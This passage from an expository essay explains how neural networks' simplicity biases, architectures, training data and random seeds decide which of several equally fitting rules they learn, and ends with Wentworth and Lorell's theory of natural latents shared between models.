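Marty and colleagues tested this with a network that had to decide whether a handwritten digit, coloured red or green, was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour gave it 75% of the time. A model that uses only colour then needs about 0.81 more bits per image to encode the labels than one that uses shape. If the shape model took 1,000 more bits to describe, the network should switch from colour to shape at about 1,230 images. If colour were right 90% of the time, the difference would fall to 0.47 bits per image and the switch should come at about 2,130 images.

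To estimate L(p) for each cue, Marty and colleagues scrambled all the other cues and trained networks on larger and larger sets of images. They added up how much worse each network predicted the next batch than a fully trained one would have. By this measure, a model is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

They found the actual switch point by shuffling one cue at a time across the test images. If shuffling the colours lowers accuracy more than shuffling the shapes does, the network relies mainly on colour. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually, presumably because a network can use both cues at once.

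More data can also lead a network away from the cue people would want it to use. In a second experiment, 15% of the labels contradicted the digit's shape, and colour alone did not predict the label. A small pattern at the edge of the image showed which of two colour codes applied, so pattern and colour together determined the label exactly, but the network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. It relied on shape at moderate N and switched to pattern and colour at large N. When there were more patterns to memorise, it switched at a larger N.

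According to a footnote in the paper that is crucial for premise 3, L depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have arbitrary knowledge about the task built into its basic operations. The choice of reference machine raises the same problem. Suppose that the shape model takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the colour model for one network, but only 200 bits more for a second network already trained on handwriting. With the 75% colour cue, the first network should switch from colour to shape at about 1,230 images and the second at about 250. Given the same 600 images, the first would classify by colour and the second by shape, although both would be minimising description length.

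In that example, more data eventually makes the two networks agree, but this does not happen when the cues are tied. If colour and shape both predict every training label perfectly, neither cue fits the data better, so N* is infinite. However many such images the networks are trained on, the cue each one uses depends only on L, which can differ between networks.

The high correlation calls for some caution because Marty and colleagues measure L by how quickly networks of the same kind learn each cue. The theory is therefore partly predicting what networks will learn from what they learn easily. But it also predicts when the switch will happen, and that prediction could have been wrong. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, because measuring L requires training many networks from scratch.

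### Small weights and short programs

A more direct link to Kolmogorov complexity comes from *weight decay*, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for a certain kind of network, the smallest weights that can compute a function reveal the length of its shortest program. If δ is the gap between neighbouring values that a weight can take, then

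min ‖θ‖ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

On the left, ‖θ‖ᵖ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, each raised to the power p. When p = 2, this is the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay penalises. The symbol ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A program can reproduce a network from a list of its non-zero weights. If there are n of them, specifying where each one belongs takes about log₂ n bits, so the program is about n log₂ n bits long. A network can store a program in the *positions* of its non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight of the smallest size adds only 1 to the left side of the formula, but its position can encode nearly log₂ K(f) bits. If the limiting formula were already accurate at a million bits, a program of that length would fit into about 50,000 such weights.

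The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The network applies the same layers repeatedly in a loop and has unlimited memory, so that it can carry out any computation. A standard network with a fixed number of layers cannot.
- The weights have a fixed precision and a maximum size.
- Training finds the best possible weights. The theorem does not cover what SGD actually reaches.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem cannot break a tie between short hypotheses. It holds for every additively optimal reference machine, including Python and machine G, which flips every output bit after the tenth, so it cannot favour "zeros forever" over "ten zeros, then ones". Changing the machine changes K(f) by a bounded number of bits, and the effect on the ratio disappears as K(f) grows.

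Musat also proves that weight decay of a suitable strength compresses complex data almost as well as choosing the most probable hypothesis under the simplicity prior. "Almost as well" again means that the ratio of the two total lengths approaches 1. Quite different hypotheses could still have totals with a ratio close to 1, such as 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 bits.

The link also does not extend easily from the best weights to random ones. Musat considers increasingly large looped networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost every network never produces any output. In both cases, drawing weights at random does not obviously yield a simplicity prior over programs. Musat calls these results partial and notes that Mingard and colleagues' positive findings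 concern networks without loops.

### How general the bias is

The preference for simplicity extends well beyond small networks with yes-or-no inputs. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* collects evidence from three kinds of model, beginning with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple sequences than smaller versions did.

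GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so the researchers also tested an earlier model, GPT-2, untrained and with random weights. They had it generate sequences of ten binary symbols and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Simple sequences again came up exponentially more often than complex ones, and training strengthened the effect.

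The third test used convolutional networks, which suit images because they treat nearby pixels as related. The researchers turned tables of data on topics such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, so neighbouring pixels had no meaningful connection. The networks still predicted well. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

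Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a version of this bound. For errors measured between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is now a small chance of failure),

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(K(h|A) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and K(h|A) is the length of the shortest program that produces the trained network h given the architecture A as input. If the network compresses to 10,000 bits, n is one million and δ is 0.01, the last term is about 0.06. The network's error rate is then at most about six percentage points higher on new data than on the training data, however many parameters it has.

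Wilson recommends what he calls a *soft inductive bias*, meaning a very flexible model with a preference for simple solutions. One example is a polynomial with a penalty that rises with the power of x:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

In this formula, wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If the data lie on a straight line, many high-order curves pass through all the points, but the line has the lowest penalty. If the data curve, the model can still use the higher powers. According to Wilson, large neural networks have a similar preference for simple functions even without an added penalty.

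The bound explains why a compressible network predicts well, but it does not show that different networks have the same standard of simplicity. It takes the architecture as given, so a function can have a short description under one architecture and a long one under another. Wilson also points out that the bound holds for any prior, including one the network does not use. A badly chosen prior only makes the bound looser.

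Teney and colleagues show that the bias toward simple functions comes partly from how networks are designed. They had an algorithm search for the activation function that gave the best predictions on each data set. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended at a smooth variant that engineers already use widely. When the task was to output the value of a pictured digit as a number instead of choosing a category, the best activation functions were irregular, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular data sets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions did about as well as the trees.

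Engineers may therefore have settled on ReLU and its relatives because their bias toward simple functions suits popular tasks such as image classification. If so, today's networks share this bias partly because people selected them for it, and a learner with a different history may not share it.

### Whether the bias is the universal prior

The networks' bias makes P(f) fall roughly as 2^(−K(f)). Mingard and colleagues note that this bias is qualitatively similar to the Solomonoff prior, because both include every hypothesis in principle and favour simpler ones exponentially. They suggest that the theory of Solomonoff induction might help to explain deep learning.

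Sterkenburg doubts that this comparison is useful or even meaningful, since every computable predictor favours simplicity under some code and approximates the Solomonoff prior of some machine. The tanh network with a weight spread of 8 therefore does both, just like the network with a spread of 1, even though it predicts much worse.

The experimental finding is still informative despite this objection. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published their algorithm decades before these experiments, so nobody designed it to match the networks. P(f) could have failed to follow it, and the match is much weaker at a weight spread of 8. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting and possibly significant, but regards it as the discovery of one particular inductive bias. On this view, the useful next step is to find out which kinds of data that bias suits.

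Premise 2 is therefore well supported for common kinds of network, provided that simplicity is judged by measures such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. We can predict that two such networks will both prefer a regular function to one that looks random, but not which function each will prefer when both candidates are simple, such as "double the input" and "add three". That may depend on the details of each network's architecture and training.

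## How different networks resolve the same ambiguous data

Researchers find out which of two simple rules a network tends to learn by training it on data that fit both, then testing it on inputs where the rules give different answers. They usually repeat the training with many *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. If runs that differ only in their seeds produce different rules, those random choices caused the difference.

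### Four puzzles for three kinds of network

Kharitonov and Chaabouni, who posed the f(3) = 6 puzzle, ran early experiments of this sort on networks that turn one sequence of symbols into another. They compared three designs. A *convolutional network* processes each symbol together with its neighbours. An *LSTM* is a *recurrent network*, which reads symbols one at a time and carries a memory forward. A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, relies on *attention*, a mechanism that lets one position in a sequence draw directly on distant ones. The networks were small, and each design had 100 runs with different seeds on each of four tasks:

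- **Count or memorise.** The only training example turns a row of a's into an equally long row of b's. The network can learn to write one b for every a, or to write the same row of b's whatever the input.
- **Add or multiply.** The only example turns, say, ten a's into twenty b's. "Add ten", "double" and "always twenty" all fit, just as three rules fit f(3) = 6.
- **Hierarchical or linear.** Four examples such as aaaabaaaa → b fit both a hierarchical rule, "copy the middle symbol", and a linear rule, "copy the fifth symbol". On the input aabaa, the hierarchical rule gives b and the linear rule gives a.
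- **Compose or memorise.** The network sees 40 made-up words with their translations. It also sees up to 36 of them after the word "thrice", with the translation written three times. For the remaining words, it can apply "thrice" or give the single translation it has memorised.

The table gives the most common outcome for each design, with the share of runs that followed the rule on every test input. Most of the remaining runs did not follow any candidate rule perfectly.

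| Task | Convolutional | Transformer | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise, 40 a's | Memorised, over 90% | Memorised, over 90% | Counted, 99% |
| Add or multiply, 20 a's | Memorised, 100% | Memorised, 100% | Doubled, 98% |
| Hierarchical or linear | Linear, 100% | Hierarchical, 69% | Hierarchical, 30% |
| Compose or memorise, 36 "thrice" examples | Composed, 75% | Memorised, 82% | No perfect runs |

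The convolutional network and the transformer had the same examples and training procedure, but they resolved the last two ties in opposite ways. The transformer found the middle of the sequence but missed the meaning of "thrice", and the convolutional network did the reverse, so neither was consistently better at finding structure.

Counting only perfect runs misses networks that nearly follow a rule, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured each rule's description length for each learner. Like Marty and colleagues' measure for colour and shape, it depends on how quickly a network learns. After training on the original examples, the network predicts the rule's outputs for the test inputs, one or a few at a time, and retrains after each step. The description length is its total log loss in bits. The total is small if the network already predicts the rule's outputs or learns the rule after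 a few of them.

On the hierarchical-or-linear task, the linear rule had a description length of almost zero for the convolutional network, and the hierarchical rule averaged about 292 bits. For the transformer, the hierarchical rule took 7 bits and the linear rule 51. Each network followed the rule that was simpler by its own measure, as premise 2 requires. But the two measures ranked the rules in opposite orders, so premise 3 fails for this pair. The difference between the rules shifted by about 336 bits from one network to the other. That shift is similar in size to the hundreds of bits that Kolmogorov guessed for a change of reference machine, although these are not program lengths.

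Some agreement between a network's choice of rule and its description lengths is expected, because a network that has adopted a rule will predict that rule's outputs well. Description length is more informative when few networks follow either rule perfectly. Only 5% of LSTMs without attention followed the hierarchical rule throughout, and none followed the linear one, but they needed half as many bits to encode the hierarchical rule's outputs as the linear rule's.

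In the adding puzzle, the rule the LSTMs learned depended on the size of the numbers. Among LSTMs without attention, 95% learned "add ten" when trained to turn ten a's into twenty b's, but 94% learned "double" when trained to turn twenty a's into forty b's. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that these networks avoid adding very large numbers. A preference for short programs would also favor doubling as the numbers grow, but only slightly, since it takes about one more bit to write 20 than 10. In a variant where ten a's became thirty b's, 92% of the same networks learned a less obvious rule, which was to write ten b's plus two more for every a.

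Most of these preferences survived changes to the size of the networks. Among 136 variations, Kharitonov and Chaabouni found only three that reversed a preference. A transformer closer in design to a modern language model showed the same preferences as the standard one. But the exceptions show that details an engineer might consider minor can change a network's preference. A network represents each symbol by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. When the list grew from 16 numbers to 256, the transformer came to favour composition as measured by description length, although only 10% of runs composed perfectly. Without *dropout*, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, the LSTMs that had doubled from twenty a's mostly favoured adding or memorising.

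### Forming a question in English

English grammar has a tie much like the one between the middle and the fifth symbol. To turn "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. This fits both a linear rule, "move the first auxiliary verb", and a hierarchical rule, "move the auxiliary verb of the main clause". For "The dog that can swim will bark", the hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the linear rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

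Chomsky argued that children must have an inborn bias towards the hierarchical rule, because they consistently use it even though they hear few sentences that would rule out the linear one. Others dispute this. To see what bias a network has, researchers leave sentences like the one about the barking dog out of the training questions. Either rule handles the familiar types of sentence perfectly. On the omitted type, a network that uses the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that uses the linear rule scores 0%.

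Researchers first looked for the cause in the architecture. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported in 2020 that only networks with sentence trees built into their design, not ordinary recurrent networks, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers did no better at first. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Petty and Frank trained each type of network ten times and checked which auxiliary it put first. The transformers' median score for the hierarchical choice was 0.03%, compared with 32.9% for one type of recurrent network.

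Petty and Frank found the same linear tendency when transformers had to make a verb agree with its subject or insert "not" into a sentence. In a fourth task, the networks had to work out whom "himself" refers to in sentences such as "The boy by the king sees himself". The transformers picked the nearest noun, the king, while LSTMs without attention had a median accuracy of 65.8%. The researchers concluded that transformers' success with grammar elsewhere came mainly from massive training sets rather than from a helpful bias.

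In 2023 Shikhar Murty and colleagues obtained the opposite result with transformers, which learned the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training questions. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to what the networks had to predict. Petty and Frank had trained their networks only to produce the question when given the statement, while Murty's had to predict every word of both, as a language model does.

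To test this explanation, Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers with five different objectives on five grammar tasks. Only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule across the tasks. On English questions, it averaged about 75% over five seeds. It also led a recurrent network to the hierarchical rule, so the effect was not limited to transformers. The next-best objective used the same kind of transformer as language modelling but did not count errors in predicting the statement. At its best, it averaged 60% on English questions, with three perfect runs out of five, and it matched language modelling on two other tasks in some settings.

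Having more to predict may favour the more complicated rule. The linear rule is simpler if the model only has to choose which auxiliary to move. But a language model also has to predict the rest of the sentence, and a grammar built on clauses and phrases may be a shorter description of whole sentences.

Ahuja and colleagues checked this by writing out rival grammars for a simpler task, making a verb agree with its subject. In one grammar the verb agrees with the true subject, and in the other it agrees with the nearest noun. Each grammar got a prior that penalises the number of grammatical categories and *production rules*, the instructions for building a phrase from its parts. In the larger of two experiments, the networks saw 120 types of sentence. The hierarchical grammar needed 38 production rules and the linear grammar needed 63. The linear grammar fitted the data slightly better, but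 its complexity more than cancelled this advantage:

| Grammar | Log prior | Log likelihood | Log posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |

Transformers trained on these sentences followed the hierarchical rule. In the smaller experiment, with only 12 sentence types, the hierarchical and linear grammars were almost the same size. A crude grammar in which any class of word can follow any other had a higher posterior probability than both. Transformers trained on the 12 types showed no preference between the two rules.

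The transformers therefore behaved as a simplicity prior would predict. The ranking also held when the researchers varied the penalty strengths in 49 ways. But they compared only two data sets, and every version of the prior measured complexity in the same notation, which linguists designed to describe phrases. The notation serves as the reference machine here, so a different notation could rank the grammars differently.

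### Training text that leaves both rules standing

Half of the training examples in these experiments are statements that the network only has to copy. McCoy and colleagues included them so that networks would be trained on all the sentence types. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that these statements determine which rule a transformer learns for questions.

They kept the training questions the same and varied only the copying. One version had no copying. In another, the copied statements put any extra clause at the end, as in "The dog will chase the cat that can swim". In a third, the clause interrupted the sentence, as in "The dog that can swim will bark". Each version used the same 50 seeds, so neither architecture nor seeds could explain a difference between versions. All the networks scored 100% on familiar questions. They strongly favoured the hierarchical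 rule when they had only interrupted sentences to copy, but none of the 50 learned it without those sentences, even when they had other statements to copy.

The copied statements do not show how to form a question, so both rules still fit every training example. But the network must also learn to predict the main verb in statements like "The dogs that chase the cat bark", which requires keeping track of "dogs" past the intervening clause. Qin and colleagues argue that this makes it worthwhile for the network to represent clauses, and it can then use that representation to form questions.

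The copied statements also had to vary in structure. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks memorised them and could not apply the hierarchical rule to new ones. Between about 5 and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the rule.

These results make it harder to say when two hypotheses tie. The two rules for questions tie if we consider them on their own. But if the hypotheses are complete grammars, the copied statements can favour the grammar with the hierarchical rule, because that grammar describes the statements more compactly. Two learners could therefore see the same questions and resolve the tie differently because the rest of their training data differed. In Bayesian terms, the other data gave them different priors for questions.

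### Identical networks that choose differently

Identical networks can break a tie in different ways, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiments on seven yes-or-no inputs, even when the rival rules are all simple. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained LSTMs with attention to turn ten a's into twenty b's, 40% learned to add ten to the number of a's, 28% to double it, and 18% to always write twenty b's.

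In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in question formation, using 80 seeds per configuration. In one set of runs, 90% of the copied statements were of the type that encourages the hierarchical rule. Most six-layer transformers in this set scored 100% on the test questions, but some scored 0%, so networks with the same architecture and training data learned opposite rules.

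The mix of copied statements changed how often each rule appeared, but runs still differed in which rule they learned. When only 10% of the statements encouraged the hierarchical rule, some runs scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Some runs still learned the linear rule when all the statements encouraged the hierarchical one. The average score doesn't show this pattern, because 80% could come from networks that are each right 80% of the time, or from a group in which four out of five networks are always right and the rest are always wrong.

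Most three-layer transformers scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. The six-layer ones usually applied one rule consistently, but the rule varied between runs. Zhao and colleagues infer that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to learn either rule fully.

Other runs never settle on one rule. Qin and colleagues tested networks every 2,000 training steps and found that some moved back and forth between the rules while their scores on familiar questions stayed perfect. The runs that did settle ended at 0% or 100%. For an unstable network, the rule an experimenter observes may depend on when training stops.

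Both rules can also exist inside one network. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer that chose the hierarchical answer 30% of the time and searched for ways to switch off some of its *attention heads*, the separate units that carry out attention. Without changing any weights, they found one set of remaining heads that always followed the hierarchical rule and another that always followed the linear rule. The same search failed on networks with random weights, so the search had not created the rules. In networks with several heads per layer, they could find both sets through most of training, even after the whole network had come to favour the hierarchical rule.

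When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a set of attention heads that followed the linear one. So it seems that evidence against a rule can prevent it from forming, rather than only shift the balance between the two rules. While the data fit both rules, a network may not have clearly chosen either, because it contains both and its behaviour depends on which is currently stronger.

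### Comparisons of architectures from 2026

More recent experiments extend the comparison to other tasks and designs, and in one of them two very different architectures resolved the ambiguity in the same way. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with *multilayer perceptrons*, plain networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Each input was a string of bits, half of which determined the correct label. The label depended on whether those bits contained an odd number of 1s, and the network had to work out which bits they were.

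Both architectures learned the correct function from 8,000 training examples of 16-bit strings and made no errors on new strings. At least 57,536 of the 65,536 possible strings never appeared in training, so at least 2^57,536 functions fitted the examples. A shared preference for regular functions over random-looking ones can explain why both architectures found the same one. In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tasks, by contrast, the rival rules were all simple.

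Perceptrons and transformers behaved differently when Paren made some of the labels wrong. A network can then fit the training set perfectly by memorising all the labels, or follow the odd-or-even rule and disagree with the wrong ones. Perceptrons were more likely to memorise, while transformers were more likely to find the rule. But transformers had more trouble with long strings. With 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps, the perceptron could handle 22-bit strings, while the transformer did no better than chance on 18-bit strings. The transformer did better with more steps, though larger data sets still slowed its learning.

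Paren attributes both results to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, which helps them ignore noise and makes complex rules harder to learn. But the differences may come partly from the setup, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptrons and, unlike them, used dropout and weight decay. More data could also make the architectures behave more alike. In one test, both learned to use the more reliable of two cues once they had at least 80,000 examples.

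*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers with recurrent networks on *state tracking*, which means keeping a record up to date as new information arrives. Its main example is adding a list of numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. A network can learn one update, "add the next number to the running total", and repeat it, or it can learn a separate method for each list length. Both solutions work equally well on the lengths in the training data but can give different answers on longer lists.

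To tell which solution a network had learned, the researchers measured how much data it needed. Let Nₙ be the smallest number of examples from which it can learn lists of length n alone, and let N_joint be the number it needs to learn all lengths from 2 to L together. Their *sharing factor* is

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn each of nine lengths separately but only 3,000 to learn them all together, κ is 9,000/3,000, or 3. A value well above 1 suggests the network uses one method for every length. A value near 1 suggests it uses separate methods, and a value below 1 means learning one length interferes with learning another.

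Recurrent networks had a sharing factor (κ) well above 1 when they had to give either the running total after each number or only the final answer. Transformers had a κ of around 1 or lower in every format. In their best format, writing out the intermediate totals after reading the whole list, κ was 0.28, so they needed more than three times as much data to learn the lengths together as to learn them separately. Networks with a high κ also worked on lists longer than those in training, while networks with a low κ did not.

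Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a transformer needed 549 examples to learn to tell whether a list of up to ten bits has an odd number of 1s, while an LSTM needed 21. Both networks received only the final answer as feedback. These are best-case figures for each architecture, because the researchers counted a task as learned if any of 15 runs succeeded.

In an ordinary programming language, a loop that repeats one update is shorter than a separate procedure for each length. A recurrent network learns the loop easily because it uses the same weights at every step. A transformer passes the whole list through a fixed number of layers, with no such loop in a single pass. Transformers therefore look less inclined towards simplicity than recurrent networks on running totals, even though they look more inclined towards it than perceptrons on noisy labels. Ranking architectures on a single scale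 of simplicity bias is misleading because they differ in which functions are simple for them, as well as in how strongly they favour simple functions.

Two further studies examine whether one set of biases can suit every task. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier search for better activation functions to transformers. They tuned the activation function and part of the attention mechanism on one task, froze them, and trained new networks from scratch. On tasks such as arithmetic, copying and checking brackets, the tuned transformers could learn two to three times as fast as standard ones. On some tasks, the accuracy of standard transformers varied widely with the random seed, and tuning removed most of this variation, which suggests that seeds matter most when the architecture has no strong bias towards the intended rule.

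But the biases that helped with one of these tasks rarely helped with another, and many made results worse. The main exceptions were closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and in reversed order. With ordinary text and computer code, Teney and colleagues found much smaller improvements, and functions tuned on one data set usually worked on the others. Standard transformers seem closer to the best design for language than to the best design for arithmetic.

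Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small language models to look for differences between domains. They tuned the shapes of two functions and passed only the 128 numbers defining those shapes to new networks. Functions tuned on mathematics questions generally did badly on language, while those tuned on language did about as well as standard functions on mathematics. Networks whose functions were tuned on text with scrambled word order performed very poorly, so the useful biases must reflect the structure of the text, not only how common each word is.

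These two studies measure how well networks predict, not which of two tied rules they adopt. No single bias was best in every domain tested, so designers of different systems have a reason to build in different biases. The studies also suggest that differences in bias matter less for ordinary language than for arithmetic or symbol puzzles.

### What carries over to large models

The networks in the question-formation experiments have around 18 million parameters, and those of Qin and colleagues have a vocabulary of 72 words. Their training data leave out the sentences that would show which rule is correct. A large model trained on books and websites will encounter many such sentences, so these experiments give little reason to expect large models to disagree about how to form an English question. In Ahuja's networks, 10,000 unambiguous examples eliminated the linear rule, which suggests that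 networks tend to agree once the evidence is available.

Zhao and colleagues tested a setting closer to large models with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models from Alibaba. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then trained the models further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the text, copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The other scored at least about 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four options.

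The split disappeared when the questions made up more than 20% of the text. It also disappeared at 10% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose runs all scored around or above chance. This experiment supports the idea that seeds can matter in pretrained models, and that more data or a larger model can reduce their effect. But it is a weak test of how such models resolve ties, because the 80 versions shared nearly all their starting weights, and a model that fails to learn the answer format has not adopted a rival rule that fits the training data equally well.

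Across the 80 runs, the overall training loss varied smoothly around a single value, while performance on the multiple-choice questions fell into separate groups. In the grammar experiments, networks that learned opposite rules were also equally accurate on familiar sentences. Two large models with nearly identical average losses could therefore behave differently on unusual inputs, and only tests on those inputs would reveal the difference. Nobody knows how often this happens, because hardly anyone trains the same large model many times.

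If models from different companies resolve a tie in the same way, comparing them does not show why, because most of them share an architecture, an objective and much of their training data. Each of these changed the outcome in the small experiments, so any of them could be the reason.

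## When learners that predict alike must share a concept

Two learners that make all the same predictions can hold quite different models, and no evidence will settle which is right. Wentworth and Lorell connect this problem with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote about empirically equivalent theories in 1975. They ask when one learner can still be certain that the other's model has a counterpart to one of its own concepts.

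### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables X and agree on how to divide X into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as readings from two places. Alice explains the data with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob with a latent variable Λ_B. They may disagree about anything outside X.

Wentworth and Lorell require each latent to account for the whole statistical connection between the two parts. Such a latent is a *mediator*. Given its value, X₁ and X₂ are independent:

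P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a loaded die is a mediator between two batches of rolls, because someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

A latent is *redundant* if each part determines it without help from the other, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A bicycle's colour is redundant over small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch is enough to work out the colour.

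A latent that is both a mediator and redundant is a *natural latent*. *A visual guide to natural latents* uses a sample of plants in which the sunflowers are tall and yellow and the tulips are short and red. Species is redundant because it can be inferred from either height or colour alone. It is also a mediator if, within each species, height and colour are independent.

The hidden switch in Alice's model of the two lamps is also natural. Either lamp reveals the switch's position, and the position determines the state of both lamps, so once the position is known, seeing one lamp gives no further information about the other.

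### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that, for any two latents Λ and Λ′ over the same observables, if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. Roughly, X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information in Λ′, and the mediator must contain any information they share.

For a proof, fix a value λ of the mediator. Let p be the probability, given λ, that Λ′ has some particular value v. Since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, either both of them equal v or neither does. Given λ, the two parts are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

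p = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v | λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = p × p

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each possible value of Λ′ is either certain or impossible once λ is fixed. Λ′ is therefore a function of Λ.

Latents in the real world rarely meet these conditions exactly, so a useful theorem has to tolerate small errors. Let H(Λ′ | X₁) be the average number of bits someone who knows X₁ would still need in order to specify Λ′. It is zero if X₁ determines Λ′. Let I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) be the number of bits that the two parts still reveal about each other once Λ is known, which is zero for a mediator. Then

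H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem in this language. It splits the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known into two parts. The part that would remain after also learning X₁ is at most H(Λ′ | X₁). The part that learning X₁ would remove is at most the sum of the other two terms, because X₁ can carry information about Λ′ only through its connection with X₂ or through what X₂ leaves uncertain about Λ′.

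The same post raises a philosophical worry about the proof, which puts both latents into one probability distribution although Alice and Bob have separate models. This isn't a problem when the redundant latent is an exact function of X₁, because Bob's model includes X₁ and he can compute the function. For other cases, the post suggests replacing entropy with Kolmogorov complexity and applying the argument to individual outcomes, which makes the result depend on a reference machine again.

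### The translation theorem

If Alice's latent Λ_A is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent Λ_B, whichever mediator Bob uses. This is because natural latents are redundant, and a mediator determines any redundant latent.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that she cannot have the guarantee in any other way. Nothing stops Bob from using X₁ itself as his latent. It is trivially a mediator, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing by looking at it again. A guarantee that covers every possible Bob must cover this one, so Λ_A has to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well have used X₂, so Λ_A has to be a function of X₂ as well. It is therefore redundant, and since Alice's latent was a mediator to begin with, it is natural. (The proof has to assume that Alice's latent is a mediator. Otherwise a constant would qualify, being a function of everything.)

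If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, and they hold the same information under different labels.

In the two-lamp example, the counterpart of Alice's switch is the left lamp in Bob's model and the right lamp in Carol's. All three share a one-bit variable, but only Alice believes in a switch, and they disagree about what cutting the wire to a lamp would do. The theorem guarantees that they share a piece of information, but not that they agree on what exists or what causes what. This is weaker than the shared ontology in premise 4.

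The function from Bob's latent to Alice's may also be hard to compute. If Bob's model stored the state of the lamps in encrypted form, Alice's latent would still be a function of his, but she might never find it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The guarantee fails if the lamps are slightly unreliable. Suppose each is lit half the time, but they now differ on 10% of occasions. In Alice's model, a hidden switch controls both lamps, and each independently fails to match it about 5.3% of the time. In Bob's model, the right lamp copies the left one 90% of the time. The two models give the same probability to every combination of lamps, so they tie again. But when the left lamp is lit, the probability that Alice's switch is on is only 94.7%, and nothing else in Bob's model narrows this down. Her latent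 is still a mediator, but it is no longer redundant, and Bob's model lacks about 0.3 bits of the information in it.

### Temperature and a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. A thermometer in any small region of the gas gives nearly the same reading, so temperature is approximately redundant. Because the molecules move chaotically, their motions in regions that are not too close together are almost independent given the temperature, so temperature is also approximately a mediator. Any other model that predicts the regions equally well and explains the whole connection between them must contain enough information to work out the temperature.

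Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could explain why old scientific concepts survive a change of theory. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory explains every connection between them, then a natural latent of the old theory has a counterpart in the new one.

In another of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. All biases are equally likely at the start. The first batch's majority is approximately redundant because the second batch usually has the same one. Someone who has seen only the second batch needs 0.058 bits on average to specify the first batch's majority.

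A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 3 percentage points. Coins within 3 points of fair make up 6% of the possibilities, and for those the majority is close to a toss-up, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. For all other coins the uncertainty is almost zero, so the average should be about 0.06 bits.

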